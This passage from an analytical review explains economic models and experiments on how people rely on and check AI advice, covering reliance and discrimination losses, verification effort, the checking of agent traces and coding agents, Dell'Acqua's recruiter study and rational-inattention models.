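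Holstein and colleagues are right about people who bear the consequences of errors but not the effort. But their inequality contains only one party's stakes, so it can't by itself show that two parties' interests conflict. If the worker and the institution have the same stakes and both count the effort, their interests don't conflict, however much effort is involved. To show a conflict, Holstein and colleagues also need the premise that pay undervalues independent judgement, as they suggest it may in medicine and law. That is probably true of many jobs, but it has to be established for each one.

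This matters when deciding whether to intervene. Getting the worker to solve would add 0.4 of value per case in the example with a stake of 10, but would lose 0.08 per case with equal stakes. Accuracy would improve by the same amount either way.

### Relying too often and relying in the wrong places

So far the person has had no way to tell good advice from bad. Most people have some idea, and they can go wrong either by accepting too much advice overall or by accepting the wrong parts of it. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) separates the losses from these two errors. It defines the reliance level as the share of cases in which the person goes with the AI, counting only cases where the person's own answer differs from the AI's.

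Suppose a reviewer and an AI disagree about 100 photographs, each with two possible labels, so that one of them must be right. On 50 clear photographs the AI is right 80% of the time. On 50 blurred ones it is right 30% of the time, and the reviewer 70%. Guo and colleagues' method compares four scores:

- The rational baseline is the better of two blanket policies. Always siding with the AI gets 40 + 15 = 55 right and always siding with oneself gets 45, so the baseline is 55.
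- The rational benchmark is the best anyone could do with the available information. Siding with the AI on the clear photographs and with oneself on the blurred ones gets 40 + 35 = 75 right, at a reliance level of 50%.
- The reviewer actually sides with the AI 70 times, on 40 clear photographs and 30 blurred ones, and gets 57 right.
- The "mis-reliant" benchmark is the best score possible at the reviewer's own reliance level. The best way to side with the AI 70 times is on all 50 clear photographs and 20 of the blurred ones, which gets 67 right.

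The reviewer gets 18 fewer right than the benchmark. Eight of these are reliance loss (75 − 67), which comes from accepting too often. The other ten are discrimination loss (67 − 57), which comes from accepting in the wrong places. Guo and colleagues divide each loss by the gap between benchmark and baseline, here 20, to get 0.4 and 0.5. A second reviewer who sided with the AI exactly 50 times, but on 25 photographs of each kind, would have no reliance loss yet get only 50 right, fewer than the reviewer who accepted too often.

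Guo and colleagues applied the method to three published experiments. In one, participants answered questions from a US law-school admission test with help from an AI about as accurate as they were. The original researchers suspected that the AI's explanations had encouraged overreliance. Participants did accept its answers more often than was ideal, but this lowered their performance very little. Nearly all of the loss came from accepting the AI's answers to the wrong questions. In another experiment, participants predicted whether defendants would be re-arrested. Those who made their own prediction before seeing the AI's had a smaller reliance loss but a slightly larger discrimination loss.

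The main analysis may overstate the discrimination losses because it treats every outcome in the data as predictable, and so counts some bad luck as participants' error. Guo and colleagues repeated the analysis with a less demanding benchmark and report that their conclusions held.

The experiment in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) shows why the distinction is useful. Reliance counted as "appropriate" when participants followed correct advice or overrode wrong advice, and this rate rose from 61.8% with the simplest display to 66.9% with the richest. It rose because participants followed more of the advice, not because they got better at telling good advice from bad. The AI was right in 75% of trials, so someone who accepted all its advice without looking would have scored 75%.

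Guo and colleagues' framework doesn't include effort. It assumes that the person has already worked out an answer before choosing between it and the AI's. For the person with 0.90 against the AI's 0.84, it would give a loss of 0.12 a case, all from overreliance, but it wouldn't weigh that loss against the 0.20 of effort needed to avoid it. The framework suits people who do the work and then defer, but people who accept the AI's answer to avoid the work have no independent answer to compare with it.

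### What an overreliance rate can show

People who often accept wrong advice aren't necessarily irrational. Biswas (2026) proves this in *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System* for a simulated user who knows the true probabilities and always picks the best option among accepting, solving and checking. If the AI is fully right 80% of the time, half right 10% and wrong 10%, and accepting is the best choice, the user's expected overreliance is 0.1 × ½ + 0.1 × 1 = 0.15. The user's regret, which is the value lost compared with the best available choice, is zero.

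Overreliance and regret can rank situations in opposite orders. In Biswas's simulations of hard tasks, users with a poor AI overrelied more than users with a good one (0.28 against 0.12) but had less regret (0.17 against 0.44). They accepted more errors with the poor AI, but they would have done badly on their own too.

Lost accuracy is better evidence of overreliance, but only if participants had enough information to work out the best choice. In *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions*, Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2024) examined 39 studies that claimed to find flaws in people's AI-assisted decisions. Only ten had given participants enough information in at least one condition. They also recommend that researchers judge participants by the same scoring rule used to reward them. Even researchers who do both can mistake a deliberate decision to save effort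 for an error, because the scoring rule doesn't include the participant's effort. Hullman and colleagues count a lapse from fatigue or inattention as a failure to choose the best action, and a deliberate decision to save effort would look the same.

The timing of the advice can help show whether people accept it to save effort. In 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, participants answered first, then saw the AI's recommendation and could revise. By then they have already worked out an answer, so switching to a less reliable one saves no effort. If they know both accuracies and still switch too often, effort is a poor explanation. It could still play a part, because people who expect advice may not try hard the first time. But the design removes most of the reason the rational-choice account gives for accepting advice, so these experiments are also a weak test of that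 account.

When the advice comes first, an experimenter can instead calculate how much someone would have to value the saved effort for accepting to be rational. Suppose participants know that solving the problem themselves takes ten seconds longer than accepting the advice and is six percentage points more accurate. If the stake is $2, someone who accepts gives up 12 cents to save ten seconds, so they value their time at about $43 an hour or more. For an online worker who usually takes jobs at $12 an hour, that suggests a mistake or a strong dislike of the task. If the stake is 10 cents, they need to value their time at only about $2 an hour, and almost anyone might reasonably accept.

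## How much checking is worth its cost

The acceptance threshold does not account for checking, which can be more or less thorough. Someone who gets a reference from an AI can glance at it, look it up in a catalogue or read the whole article. In *Delegation and Verification Under AI*, Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi work out how much checking a rational worker would do and whether that amount would satisfy the worker's institution.

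### Adding checking to the model

The worker chooses d, the probability of handing the task to the AI, and s, the effort put into checking the AI's answer. Both range from 0 to 1, and d = 0 means always working by hand.

The chance of catching an AI error, φ(s), depends on this effort and on the worker's skill at checking, k. It has diminishing returns, because a first look turns up the obvious errors and further checking turns up fewer. In their main example, Huang and colleagues use

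φ(s) = 1 − 1/(1 + 2ks)

A worker with k = 1 catches a third of the AI's errors with 0.25 units of effort, half with 0.5 and two-thirds with 1. (Huang and colleagues write α for this skill. Workers also differ in speed, which enters through λ, the effort of doing the task by hand.)

A worker who catches an error discards the AI's answer and does the task by hand, with the usual chance P_H of getting it right. The final answer is therefore correct with probability

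(1 − d) × P_H + d × [P_AI + (1 − P_AI) × φ(s) × P_H]

The first term covers work by hand. The terms in square brackets cover the two ways a task can succeed after the worker hands it over: the AI is right, or the AI is wrong and the worker notices and then gets it right. The expected effort is

(1 − d) × λ + d × [s + (1 − P_AI) × φ(s) × λ]

The worker's utility is the probability of success times the stake γ + β, minus β, minus the worker's effort. The institution's utility has the same form, but it uses the institution's own reward and penalty and subtracts only part of the worker's effort.

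### Two workers who look alike without AI

In the default example, the AI is right 65% of the time and the worker 75%. The worker gains 8 from a correct answer and loses 6 from a wrong one, a stake of 14. The institution gains 14 and loses 12, a stake of 26, and bears 0.3 of the worker's effort. Huang and colleagues chose these numbers to show the model's patterns, not to match any real job. Doing the task by hand takes between 0 and 5 units of effort. Suppose a worker is at the midpoint, λ = 2.5.

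Working by hand is worth 0.75 × 14 − 6 − 2.5 = 2.0 to this worker. Accepting the AI's answer unchecked is worth 0.65 × 14 − 6 = 3.1. The worker will therefore give the task to the AI and only has to decide how much to check.

Checking helps only if the AI is wrong, which happens 35% of the time, and the worker notices. Redoing the task then recovers 0.75 × 14 = 10.5 on average for 2.5 of effort, a net gain of 8. The value of checking, which Huang and colleagues call the verification surplus, is

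0.35 × 8 × φ(s) − s = 2.8 × φ(s) − s

or, in general, (1 − P_AI) × [(γ + β) × P_H − λ] × φ(s) − s.

At the start of checking, φ rises by 2k per unit of effort, so the first bit of effort returns 2.8 × 2k = 5.6k per unit. That is worthwhile only if k is above 1/5.6, or about 0.18. Below this level, even a quick look takes more effort than it is likely to repay, and a longer look is worse. Above it, the worker keeps checking until one more unit of effort would return exactly one unit, which happens at

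s = (√(5.6k) − 1)/(2k)

The table compares a poor checker with a good one.

| | By hand | With AI, k = 0.1 | With AI, k = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking effort | none | 0 | 0.68 |
| AI errors caught | none | 0% | 58% |
| Probability of success | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.80 |
| Value to the worker | 2.0 | 3.1 | 4.0 |
| Value to the institution | 6.75 | 4.9 | 8.5 |

Before the workers had the AI, the institution had no reason to prefer either one. The AI makes both workers better off, but it makes only one more useful to the institution. The poor checker overrelies on the AI if we measure overreliance by lost accuracy or by value lost to the institution, but not if we measure it by value lost to the worker.

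Requiring everyone to check the AI's answers wouldn't solve this. Even at the maximum effort of 1, the poor checker would catch only a sixth of the errors and succeed 69% of the time. That would be worth about 5.7 to the institution, less than the 6.75 it got when the same person worked by hand.

Workers between the two can check a fair amount and still leave the institution worse off. With these numbers, the institution doesn't break even until skill reaches about 0.37, where the worker catches 31% of the AI's errors. Accuracy doesn't return to 75% until skill reaches about 0.47. Between 0.37 and 0.47, the finished work is slightly less accurate than before, but the institution is better off because the effort it saves outweighs the lost accuracy.

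### Sudden switches

Huang and colleagues emphasise that a small difference between two workers can lead one to hand over all of the work and the other none. For any fixed amount of checking, the worker's utility changes at a constant rate as d, the amount of work handed over, increases. So if handing over some of the work is better than handing over none, handing over all of it is better still.

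Suppose a faster worker can do the task by hand for 1 unit of effort instead of 2.5. Working by hand is then worth 3.5, compared with 3.1 for accepting the AI's output unchecked. Handing over the task and checking the result is worth 3.1 plus the best verification surplus. That surplus grows smoothly with skill and reaches 0.4, enough to match working by hand, at a skill of about 0.353. At a skill of 0.35, the worker does everything by hand. At 0.36, the worker hands over everything and puts 0.76 units of effort into checking, although they gain less than 0.02 by switching.

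This switch lowers the institution's value from 7.2 to 7.05. Better checking skill can therefore make a worker's output less valuable to the institution. The effect is small in this example. It occurs only for skills between about 0.353 and 0.388, and reduces the institution's value by at most about 0.2.

A difference in speed can matter much more. Someone too poor at checking to bother with it either accepts the AI's answer or solves the problem again, and the switch between the two comes at λ = 0.10 × 14 = 1.4. A poor checker just faster than that does the work by hand, with a success rate of 75% and a value to the institution of about 7.1. One just slower accepts every answer, with a success rate of 65% and a value of about 4.9.

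The change from unchecked to checked delegation is gradual in Huang and colleagues' main example, although they describe it as abrupt. A worker with λ = 2.5 and a skill of 0.2 is just past the point where checking becomes worthwhile, and puts in only 0.15 units of effort to catch 6% of errors. The change is abrupt if a brief check finds almost nothing, as when a reviewer has to understand a long document before noticing any errors in it. Huang and colleagues try such a detection function and find that workers go straight from no checking to a substantial amount.

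They suggest that these switches could explain why accountability sometimes fails suddenly in AI-assisted work. That is plausible for one person, but across a large workforce the change would probably look gradual, because people with different speeds and skills would switch at different points. Even for one person, a small extra cost that rises with the share of work handed over is enough to create a stage of partial delegation.

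A more accurate AI can also move workers across one of these boundaries. Suppose the fast worker has a checking skill of 0.1 and the AI's accuracy rises from 65% to 70%. The AI now exceeds this worker's acceptance threshold of 0.75 − 1/14, or about 68%, so they stop working by hand and accept every answer unchecked. Their success rate falls from 75% to 70%, and the institution's value falls from 7.2 to 6.2. For the slower worker, who was already accepting everything, the same improvement raises the institution's value from 4.9 to 6.2. Whether the institution gains from the upgrade depends on how many of its staff are in each position.

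### Mistaken beliefs, time limits and hard tasks

Overestimating the AI's accuracy does more harm than a real improvement of the same size. If the fast worker with a skill of 0.1 believes the AI is right 70% of the time when it is actually right 65% of the time, they accept every answer and the institution gets 4.9 instead of 7.2. Huang and colleagues find that such overestimates widen the range of workers whose output gets worse with AI.

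Time limits can have a similar effect on people who have no mistaken beliefs. With a limit of 0.6 units of effort per task, the fast worker can no longer do the task by hand, which takes 1 unit. Checking isn't worthwhile at a skill of 0.1, so the worker accepts the AI's answer, and the institution again gets 4.9. The limit hardly affects the good checker from the table. Their checking falls from 0.68 to 0.6, which lowers their success rate from 80% to 79%. However, Huang and colleagues don't count the effort of redoing a task toward the limit. If they did, the good checker would often find an error and have no time to correct it.

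In their model of task difficulty, the AI's accuracy falls from 100% on the easiest tasks to 30% on the hardest, while the worker's falls from 100% to 50%. Harder tasks also take more effort to do and to check. Averaging over easy and hard tasks makes the boundaries between kinds of worker less sharp, but some workers still become more valuable with AI and others less valuable.

Under the same settings, a mediocre checker checks tasks of middling difficulty and accepts the AI's answers to both the easiest and the hardest ones. This happens, for example, with a worker who has a skill of 0.2 and needs 2.5 units of effort for a task of medium difficulty. The AI makes too few errors on easy tasks to justify looking for them. It makes plenty on hard tasks, but finding them takes more effort, and redoing the work is laborious and often fails. On the hardest tasks, the worker accepts answers that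 are wrong 70% of the time, because doing the task by hand would take 5 units of effort and still fail half the time.

### How checking changes with the error rate

In *Counting the Bandages*, Lijo (2026) uses a similar model, with everything measured in minutes, to ask how checking should change as an AI improves. Suppose a reviewer takes five minutes on average to find an error in a draft that has one. An error takes 10 minutes to fix if caught and 600 if missed. If the AI's error rate is ε, the first minute of checking has roughly an ε/5 chance of finding an error, and finding one saves 590 minutes. Checking is therefore worthwhile only if ε is above 5/590, or about 0.85%.

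When the AI's error rate, ε, is above 0.85%, the best checking time is 5 × ln(ε/0.0085) minutes. This is about 12 minutes for an AI that is wrong 10% of the time and under a minute for one that is wrong 1% of the time. In both cases, 0.85% of drafts go out with an error, so the better AI saves the reviewer time but doesn't make the finished work more accurate.

That result depends on the reviewer knowing the error rate. A reviewer who believes it is 1% when it is 10% checks for under a minute and lets errors through in about 8.5% of drafts. This saves 12 minutes per draft but causes an average of 46 minutes of extra trouble later. These figures depend on how quickly checking finds errors, but Lijo proves that, for any detection curve, overestimating the AI never leads a reviewer to check more or let fewer errors through.

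The reviewer in this calculation also counts all 600 minutes of trouble, even though someone else may have to deal with it. If the reviewer counted only 60 of them, checking would be worthwhile only if the error rate exceeded 5/50, or 10%.

Lijo tested the model on an AI reviewer that could look up as many as nine figures in each financial brief. The reviewer checked more when its instructions stated a higher error rate, but in 96% of reviews it looked up either none of the figures or all of them. The instructions included the costs of checking and of missing an error, so the experiment shows how one AI model acted on those stated costs and provides little evidence about how people would.

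### A trial fit to X-ray readings

Huang and colleagues use a set of X-ray diagnoses to show how an institution might estimate the model's quantities from its own records. The data cover 33 clinicians who read X-rays both with and without an AI's predictions. The worked example uses one clinician's readings of 38 cases, where a case counts as correct only if all 14 findings matched the experts' labels.

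On this measure the clinician got 44.7% right alone, the AI got 36.8%, and the clinician with the AI got 39.5%. Huang and colleagues estimate from the difference between the last two figures that the clinician caught about 9% of the AI's errors. That difference is only one case out of 38, so the estimate could easily have been zero or twice as large.

Huang and colleagues also removed the cases in which the clinician had overruled a correct AI answer, about 5% of the total, because workers in their model never make that mistake. The clinician took longer on average with the AI than without it, and they calculated the checking time by subtracting an estimate of the time spent entering data. Huang and colleagues rightly present all this as an illustration of the model, not a test of it.

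### Checking the work of AI agents

The model treats checking as a single quantity of effort, but that effort can be hard to limit when an AI agent has done the work. Agents work in many steps, such as visiting websites and running code, and usually leave a record of those steps, called a trace. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that the cost of having AI do a task is falling faster than the cost of verifying the result, which encourages businesses to use results unverified. In the worked example, the AI's labour is already free, so only the cost of verification matters. Doubling the effort of checking doubles the minimum skill at which checking is worthwhile, from 0.18 to 0.36.

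*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of how well people check Magentic-UI, an agent that browses the web for a user. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology firm.

In the first, participants ran three tasks at once while the agent showed its plan, its actions and screenshots. The tasks were to order a pizza, list a recipe site's tuna appetisers, and work out how much a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes. Participants and agent together got the pizza order wrong in one of nine attempts, the recipe list in five of ten, and the aquarium savings in ten of twelve. These counts exclude attempts that ran out of time or hit technical problems.

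Some of these errors were easy to miss. In six of the aquarium attempts, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Three participants noticed, but none of them got the right answer. In the model's terms, they caught the error but the second attempt also failed. Another participant saw that the agent wasn't using the official website and decided to trust it anyway.

The second study tested three ways of summarising a trace: a flowchart of the agent's steps, a written summary with links to evidence, and a checklist of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. For each design, participants judged two wrong answers and one right one, all of them finished. They recognised 39% of the wrong answers as wrong with the flowchart, 52% with the written summary and 65% with the checklist. Many who accepted a wrong answer said the agent's process had seemed reasonable. Each design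 was tested on different tasks, so differences in difficulty may explain some of the gap.

Checking took an average of 6.5 minutes with the first two designs and nearly 9 with the checklist. Participants had estimated that doing the tasks themselves would take between 7 and 8 minutes. The comparison is rough, because the checking times include thinking aloud and writing answers, and the highest estimate participants could give was "10+". But if checking takes about as long as doing the task and still misses a third or more of the errors, a careful person may as well do the task, and someone in a hurry will be tempted to accept the AI's answer.

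For the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues built an interface that linked the checklist to the relevant parts of the trace. Twelve new participants each judged eight answers, half of them wrong, using the new interface for four and the ordinary trace for the other four. They had about five minutes per answer and could search the web.

Participants accepted 11 of 24 wrong answers with the ordinary trace and the same number with the new interface. When they spotted an error, they took 230 seconds with the new interface and 271 with the trace, though with so few people that difference could be chance. Their confidence in the wrong answers they accepted rose from 3.6 on a seven-point scale with the trace to 4.8 with the new interface.

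Under the model, easier checking should lead a rational worker to catch more errors, but here it didn't. One possible reason is that the checklist showed a green tick wherever the agent's trace recorded a requirement as met, even if the trace was wrong. Workers in the model also know how likely their checking is to find an error, but these participants became more confident without getting better at finding errors.

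Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, found similar overconfidence among 36 people programming with a coding agent. In some tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that the provided tests didn't catch. Participants resolved 28 of 71 such defects. In 79% of the cases where they missed one, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5.

Other results from the experiment fit the model better. Beginners resolved 17% of the hidden defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they resolved the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Some of the extra time must have gone into fixing the code, so the gap overstates how much longer they checked.

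The order of the tasks also mattered. Huang and colleagues' model doesn't account for this, because it treats each task as a one-off by a worker whose abilities never change. Participants caught 12 of 24 hidden defects when the previous task had failed visibly, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came between the visible failure and the hidden defect. The second figure comes from six people, though the difference remained after Dissanayake and colleagues adjusted for task difficulty. Abilities may also change over longer periods. In interviews before the experiment, one regular AI user said "my coding skills are getting rusty" from generating everything with AI. A programmer whose skills declined would become slower by hand and less likely to succeed, and both changes would make accepting the AI's next answer more attractive.

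## Whether more accurate advice can lead to worse decisions

When the AI in the delegation model became slightly more accurate, a fast worker began to accept every answer and got fewer tasks right. How often better advice has this effect depends on how much effort it takes to improve on the advice. Researchers who make different assumptions about that effort have reached opposite conclusions.

### A fixed price for the truth

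Dell'Acqua's 2022 working paper *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* models a recruiter who must decide whether a job candidate is good enough to hire. The recruiter receives a payoff of 1 for a correct decision and 0 for a wrong one. The recruiter can decide on the AI's advice alone, or learn the truth about the candidate through effort that reduces the payoff by a fixed amount C, where C is less than one half.

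Learning the truth is worth 1 − C. Deciding on the advice alone is worth the probability that the decision is right. The recruiter therefore makes the effort only if their belief that the candidate is good lies between C and 1 − C. (This is the acceptance threshold again, for someone with a stake of 1 whose own answer is always right.)

Suppose C, the effort of learning the truth, is 0.2 and half the candidates are good. Without an AI, guessing is worth 0.50 and checking is worth 0.80, so the recruiter checks and is always right. Suppose an AI then recommends a candidate, raising the recruiter's belief that the candidate is good from 0.5 to 0.85. Accepting without checking is now worth 0.85, which is more than 0.80, so the recruiter stops checking. Accuracy falls from 1 to 0.85, while net utility, the value left after subtracting effort, rises from 0.80 to 0.85. If a less accurate AI had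 raised the belief only to 0.75, the recruiter would have kept checking and accuracy would have stayed at 1.

In the full model, the AI gives each candidate a score s between 0 and 1, and the parameter a sets how precise the scores are. Good candidates' scores have density a × s^(a−1), and bad candidates' scores have the mirror image, a × (1 − s)^(a−1). When a is 1, every score is equally likely for both kinds of candidate, so the scores are useless. As a grows, good candidates' scores cluster near 1 and bad candidates' near 0.

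If half the candidates are good, the odds that a candidate with score s is good are (s/(1 − s))^(a−1). With C at 0.2, the recruiter investigates when these odds are between 1:4 and 4:1. At a = 2, a score of 0.6 gives odds of 1.5:1, so the recruiter investigates. A score of 0.9 gives odds of 9:1, so the recruiter accepts. The table below shows the results for several values of a.

| Precision (a) | AI's accuracy alone | Cases the recruiter investigates | Accuracy of final decisions | Net utility |
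|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 100% | 100% | 0.80 |
| 1.5 | 65% | 90% | 98.6% | 0.81 |
| 2 | 75% | 60% | 96.0% | 0.84 |
| 3 | 88% | 26% | 96.3% | 0.91 |
| 5 | 97% | 6% | 98.8% | 0.98 |

As the AI becomes more precise, final accuracy falls to a low of about 95.6%, when the AI alone is right 80% of the time, and then climbs back toward 100%. A more precise AI makes fewer mistakes, but the recruiter also investigates fewer cases and so catches fewer of those mistakes. At low precision, the loss from investigating less outweighs the AI's improvement, but it shrinks as the AI's mistakes become rare. The recruiter's net utility rises with precision throughout, so the recruiter always prefers the better AI.

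Whether an upgrade does harm depends on C. If C is 0.1, replacing an AI that is right 75% of the time with one that is right 85% of the time lowers final accuracy from 99.0% to 98.4%. If C is 0.3, the same upgrade raises it from 91.0% to 92.9%, because the recruiter was already accepting much of the weaker AI's advice.

The U shape also depends on effort always revealing the truth. Dell'Acqua notes that if effort improved accuracy without making it perfect, the curve would be J-shaped, with a perfect AI doing better than no AI. He also assumes in his proof that a recruiter without useful advice would do the work. If only 10% of candidates were good and C were 0.2, the recruiter would reject everyone without investigating and be right 90% of the time. If an AI then raised the recruiter's belief to 0.4 for some candidates, the recruiter would investigate them.

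### The recruitment experiment

Dell'Acqua tested the idea on 181 professional recruiters hired through an online freelancing platform. Each assessed 44 applications for a software engineering job and chose whom to interview based only on mathematical ability. He built the applications from an OECD survey that had tested adults' numeracy, so he knew which decisions were correct.

He assigned the recruiters at random to four groups of 45 or 46. One group had no AI, and the other three each had an AI that was right about 75% of the time, about 85% of the time, or practically always. The two imperfect AIs came from an earlier experiment in which about 400 software engineers had written algorithms to predict numeracy. The near-perfect one reported the true answer. Recruiters knew their AI's accuracy from the instructions.

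The recruiters assessed 12 practice applications with feedback, four of them without AI help, and then 32 without feedback, which supply the main results. Dell'Acqua paid them their usual hourly rate for one hour, which averaged $40.25, plus a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy. He measured effort by the seconds spent on each application and the number of clicks, since recruiters had to click to open each section of a CV. He counted correct decisions and also scored each decision on a ten-point scale that combined correctness with the recruiter's stated confidence. A confident correct answer scored highest and a confident wrong one lowest.

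The table adds his estimated effects to the averages for the group without AI. It leaves out 19 recruiters who failed an attention check.

| | No AI | 75% AI | 85% AI | Near-perfect AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendations followed | n/a | 53% | 74% | 85% |
| Correct decisions | 72.3% | 75.4% | 74.4% | 84.8% |
| Ten-point accuracy score | 7.08 | 7.37 | 7.16 | 7.84 |
| Seconds per application | 20.2 | 30.2 | 18.8 | 18.8 |
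| Clicks per application | 8.1 | 8.7 | 8.2 | 8.1 |

The paper's main finding is that recruiters with the better imperfect AI were less accurate than those with the worse one. Their share of correct decisions was one percentage point lower, and chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about half the time (p = 0.52). The evidence is stronger on the ten-point scale (p = 0.06, or 0.05 after adjusting for experience and performance in the first four rounds). But that scale mixes accuracy with confidence, so recruiters with the worse (75%) AI may have been better at judging their own certainty without making better choices.

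The difference in time is much clearer. Recruiters with the 75% AI spent over 11 seconds longer on each application than those with the 85% AI, which is very unlikely to be due to chance. The difference in clicks was small and could easily be chance, so recruiters with the 75% AI seem to have opened about as many sections but thought about them for longer.

This fits the model only in part. The model predicts that recruiters without AI will work at least as hard as anyone, provided they would investigate without advice. But they spent only about as long as recruiters with the 85% AI. The evidence that a mediocre AI made people work harder is therefore stronger than the evidence that a good one made them stop. The extra time recruiters spent with the mediocre AI, compared with the group without AI, also fell from 12.5 seconds in the first 16 scored applications to 7.8 in the last 16, while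 the gain in accuracy stayed at about three points.

The 53% of recommendations followed in the 75% group is hard to reconcile with the other figures. If following a recommendation means making the decision the AI recommended, recruiters in this group could get 75.4% of decisions right only by overruling about 95% of the AI's mistakes and nearly a third of its correct recommendations. That would be a surprisingly high rate of error detection for people who would be right 72% of the time on their own. In the near-perfect group, the share of recommendations followed matches the share of correct decisions, as it should under this definition.

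Dell'Acqua attributes the benefit of the weaker AI mostly to experienced recruiters. Among the 72% who reported considerable experience in recruiting, the 75% AI raised correct decisions by 3.1 points and the 85% AI by 1.0. Among the rest, the gains were 0.4 and 2.5 points. Experienced recruiters also gained less from the near-perfect AI (10.9 points against 16.8), which he takes to suggest that they were more willing to overrule it. Those who had used AI in recruiting before spent 16 extra seconds per application with the 75% AI, compared with 7 for those who hadn't. His explanation is reasonable, but the gains of 3.1 and 0.4 points from the 75% AI have standard errors of 1.7 and 2.6 points, so the two groups may not differ.

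In the blog post *Human-AI collaboration*, Collins (2024) points out that the 85% accurate AI working alone would have beaten the recruiters who used it by more than ten percentage points. This seriously weakens the experiment as a test of the model. The model assumes that effort reveals the truth, but recruiters working alone were right only 72% of the time, less often than either imperfect AI. Unless they could tell which recommendations were wrong, they would have done better to accept them all, even if they didn't mind the work. Recruiters with the near-perfect AI overruled it in 15% of cases, which lowered their accuracy and saved them no effort.

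Collins also notes that participants read that the 85% AI had performed "very well" and made "a few" mistakes, while the 75% AI had performed "well" and made "some". Either the wording or the percentages could have produced the difference in results. He suspects that the accuracy result would not replicate, but is more optimistic about the results on time and effort. In December 2024 the paper was still a working paper, and Collins called for a replication that varied the wording separately from the numbers.

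### Evidence that takes less effort as doubt shrinks

Boyacı, Canyakmaz and de Véricourt (2024), in *Human and Machine*, reach the opposite conclusion about accuracy. They use rational inattention, a family of models in which people choose how much and what kind of evidence to gather, and spend more effort on more informative evidence.

The usual measure of how informative evidence is comes from information theory. A belief μ between two possibilities has entropy

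H(μ) = −μ × ln μ − (1 − μ) × ln(1 − μ)

Entropy measures uncertainty. It is 0.69 when μ is 0.5, 0.42 when μ is 0.85, and zero when the person is certain. The effort of gathering evidence is the expected drop in entropy multiplied by a cost weight, κ, which is larger for people who are tired, rushed or doing several things at once. (Boyacı and colleagues write the weight as λ.)

Suppose a correct decision is worth 1, a wrong one is worth nothing, and the person gathers evidence until they are confident to degree g in one answer or the other. Their net utility is

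g − κ × [H(μ) − H(g)]

The starting belief μ appears only in H(μ), which doesn't change with g. The best stopping point is therefore the same wherever the person starts, as long as they start out less sure than that. Setting the derivative with respect to g to zero gives ln(g/(1 − g)) = 1/κ, or

g = e^(1/κ) / (e^(1/κ) + 1)

With κ at 0.5, g is about 0.88. Someone who starts out 50% sure gathers evidence until they are 88% sure, which takes 0.164 units of effort. If advice first makes them 85% sure, they still continue to 88%, but this takes only 0.029 units. They are right 88% of the time in both cases. If the advice makes them 95% sure, they accept it at once and are right 95% of the time.

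Boyacı and colleagues prove that using the machine never lowers a person's average accuracy, even if the person only partly trusts it. Advice can therefore replace effort without making decisions less accurate on average.

They also find that advice can increase effort. The machine in their main model reads part of the evidence perfectly, so a negative result is conclusive but a positive one isn't. Suppose 20% of a doctor's patients have a disease. If the machine rules it out with certainty for 60% of patients, half of the remaining 40% have it.

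When κ is 0.5, the doctor without the machine investigates every case until she is 88% confident. With the machine, she investigates only 40% of cases, but those are harder, so her average effort falls only slightly, from 0.068 to 0.066. Her accuracy rises from 88% to 95%.

If time pressure doubles κ to 1, the doctor stops gathering evidence at 73% confidence. She is already 80% sure that any given patient is healthy, so without the machine she declares everyone healthy and makes no effort. With it, she investigates the 40% of patients whose results leave her undecided. Her average effort rises from zero to 0.044 and her accuracy from 80% to 89%, but about 5% of all patients now get a false diagnosis of disease, an error she never made before. Boyacı and colleagues likewise find that the machine raises effort when people are under the greatest mental strain, and that it can make false positives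 more common while reducing errors overall.

### Why the two models disagree

Dell'Acqua's recruiter and Boyacı and colleagues' decision-maker respond differently to the same advice because their effort costs are calculated differently. Advice that moves a belief from 0.5 to 0.85 removes some of the uncertainty. With entropy costs, the decision-maker's effort depends only on how much of the remaining uncertainty they resolve, and they can stop at any point. Dell'Acqua's recruiter faces a fixed effort cost of 0.2 however little uncertainty remains, which is more than the 0.15 of accuracy left to gain at 0.85.

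Making the truth easier to learn as uncertainty falls isn't enough by itself to protect accuracy. Suppose effort depends on entropy, with κ at 0.5, but the person can only learn the whole truth or nothing. At a belief of 0.5, learning the truth takes 0.35 units of effort and adds 0.50 to the chance of being right, so the person learns it. At 0.85, it takes 0.21 and adds 0.15, so they don't. Accuracy falls from 1 to 0.85, just as it does when learning the truth takes a fixed amount of effort. The protection comes from being able to gather a little more evidence for a little more effort.

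Real tasks vary in how easily one can do only part of the work. Ordering a laboratory test or phoning a former employer takes about the same effort whether one is 50% or 85% sure, and it's hard to do half of it. Reading a file or studying an X-ray is more gradual, since one can stop at any point. The recruiters in the experiment could open as few sections of a CV as they liked, so their task may have been closer to Boyacı and colleagues' model than to Dell'Acqua's.

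### More than two possible answers

*Does AI Help or Harm?* gives a general test for when advice can lower the value of the final decision. The test considers how this value depends on the person's starting belief, given that they gather whatever evidence is worth the effort. The effort itself is not subtracted from the value. If the value is a convex function of the starting belief, no advice can lower it on average. If the function isn't convex, some advice with only two possible messages will lower the value on average for at least one starting belief.

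Advice spreads beliefs out without changing their average. If half the messages move a person from 0.5 to 0.85, the other half must move them to 0.15. On a graph of decision value against starting belief, the average value with advice is the height at 0.5 of the straight line joining the points at 0.15 and 0.85. If the curve is convex, this line is never below it, so advice can't lower the average value. In Dell'Acqua's model, the value is 1 at 0.5 but 0.85 at both ends of the line, so advice lowers the average value from 1 to 0.85. In Boyacı and colleagues' model, the curve is convex because it is flat at 0.88 across the middle and rises toward 1 at each end.

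With two possible states of the world, the function is always convex, whatever the actions and payoffs. This holds for entropy and many other measures of uncertainty, but only if people can choose any evidence and their effort depends on how much uncertainty that evidence removes. Dell'Acqua's model requires the same effort however much uncertainty the evidence removes, so more accurate advice can cause harm even with only two states.

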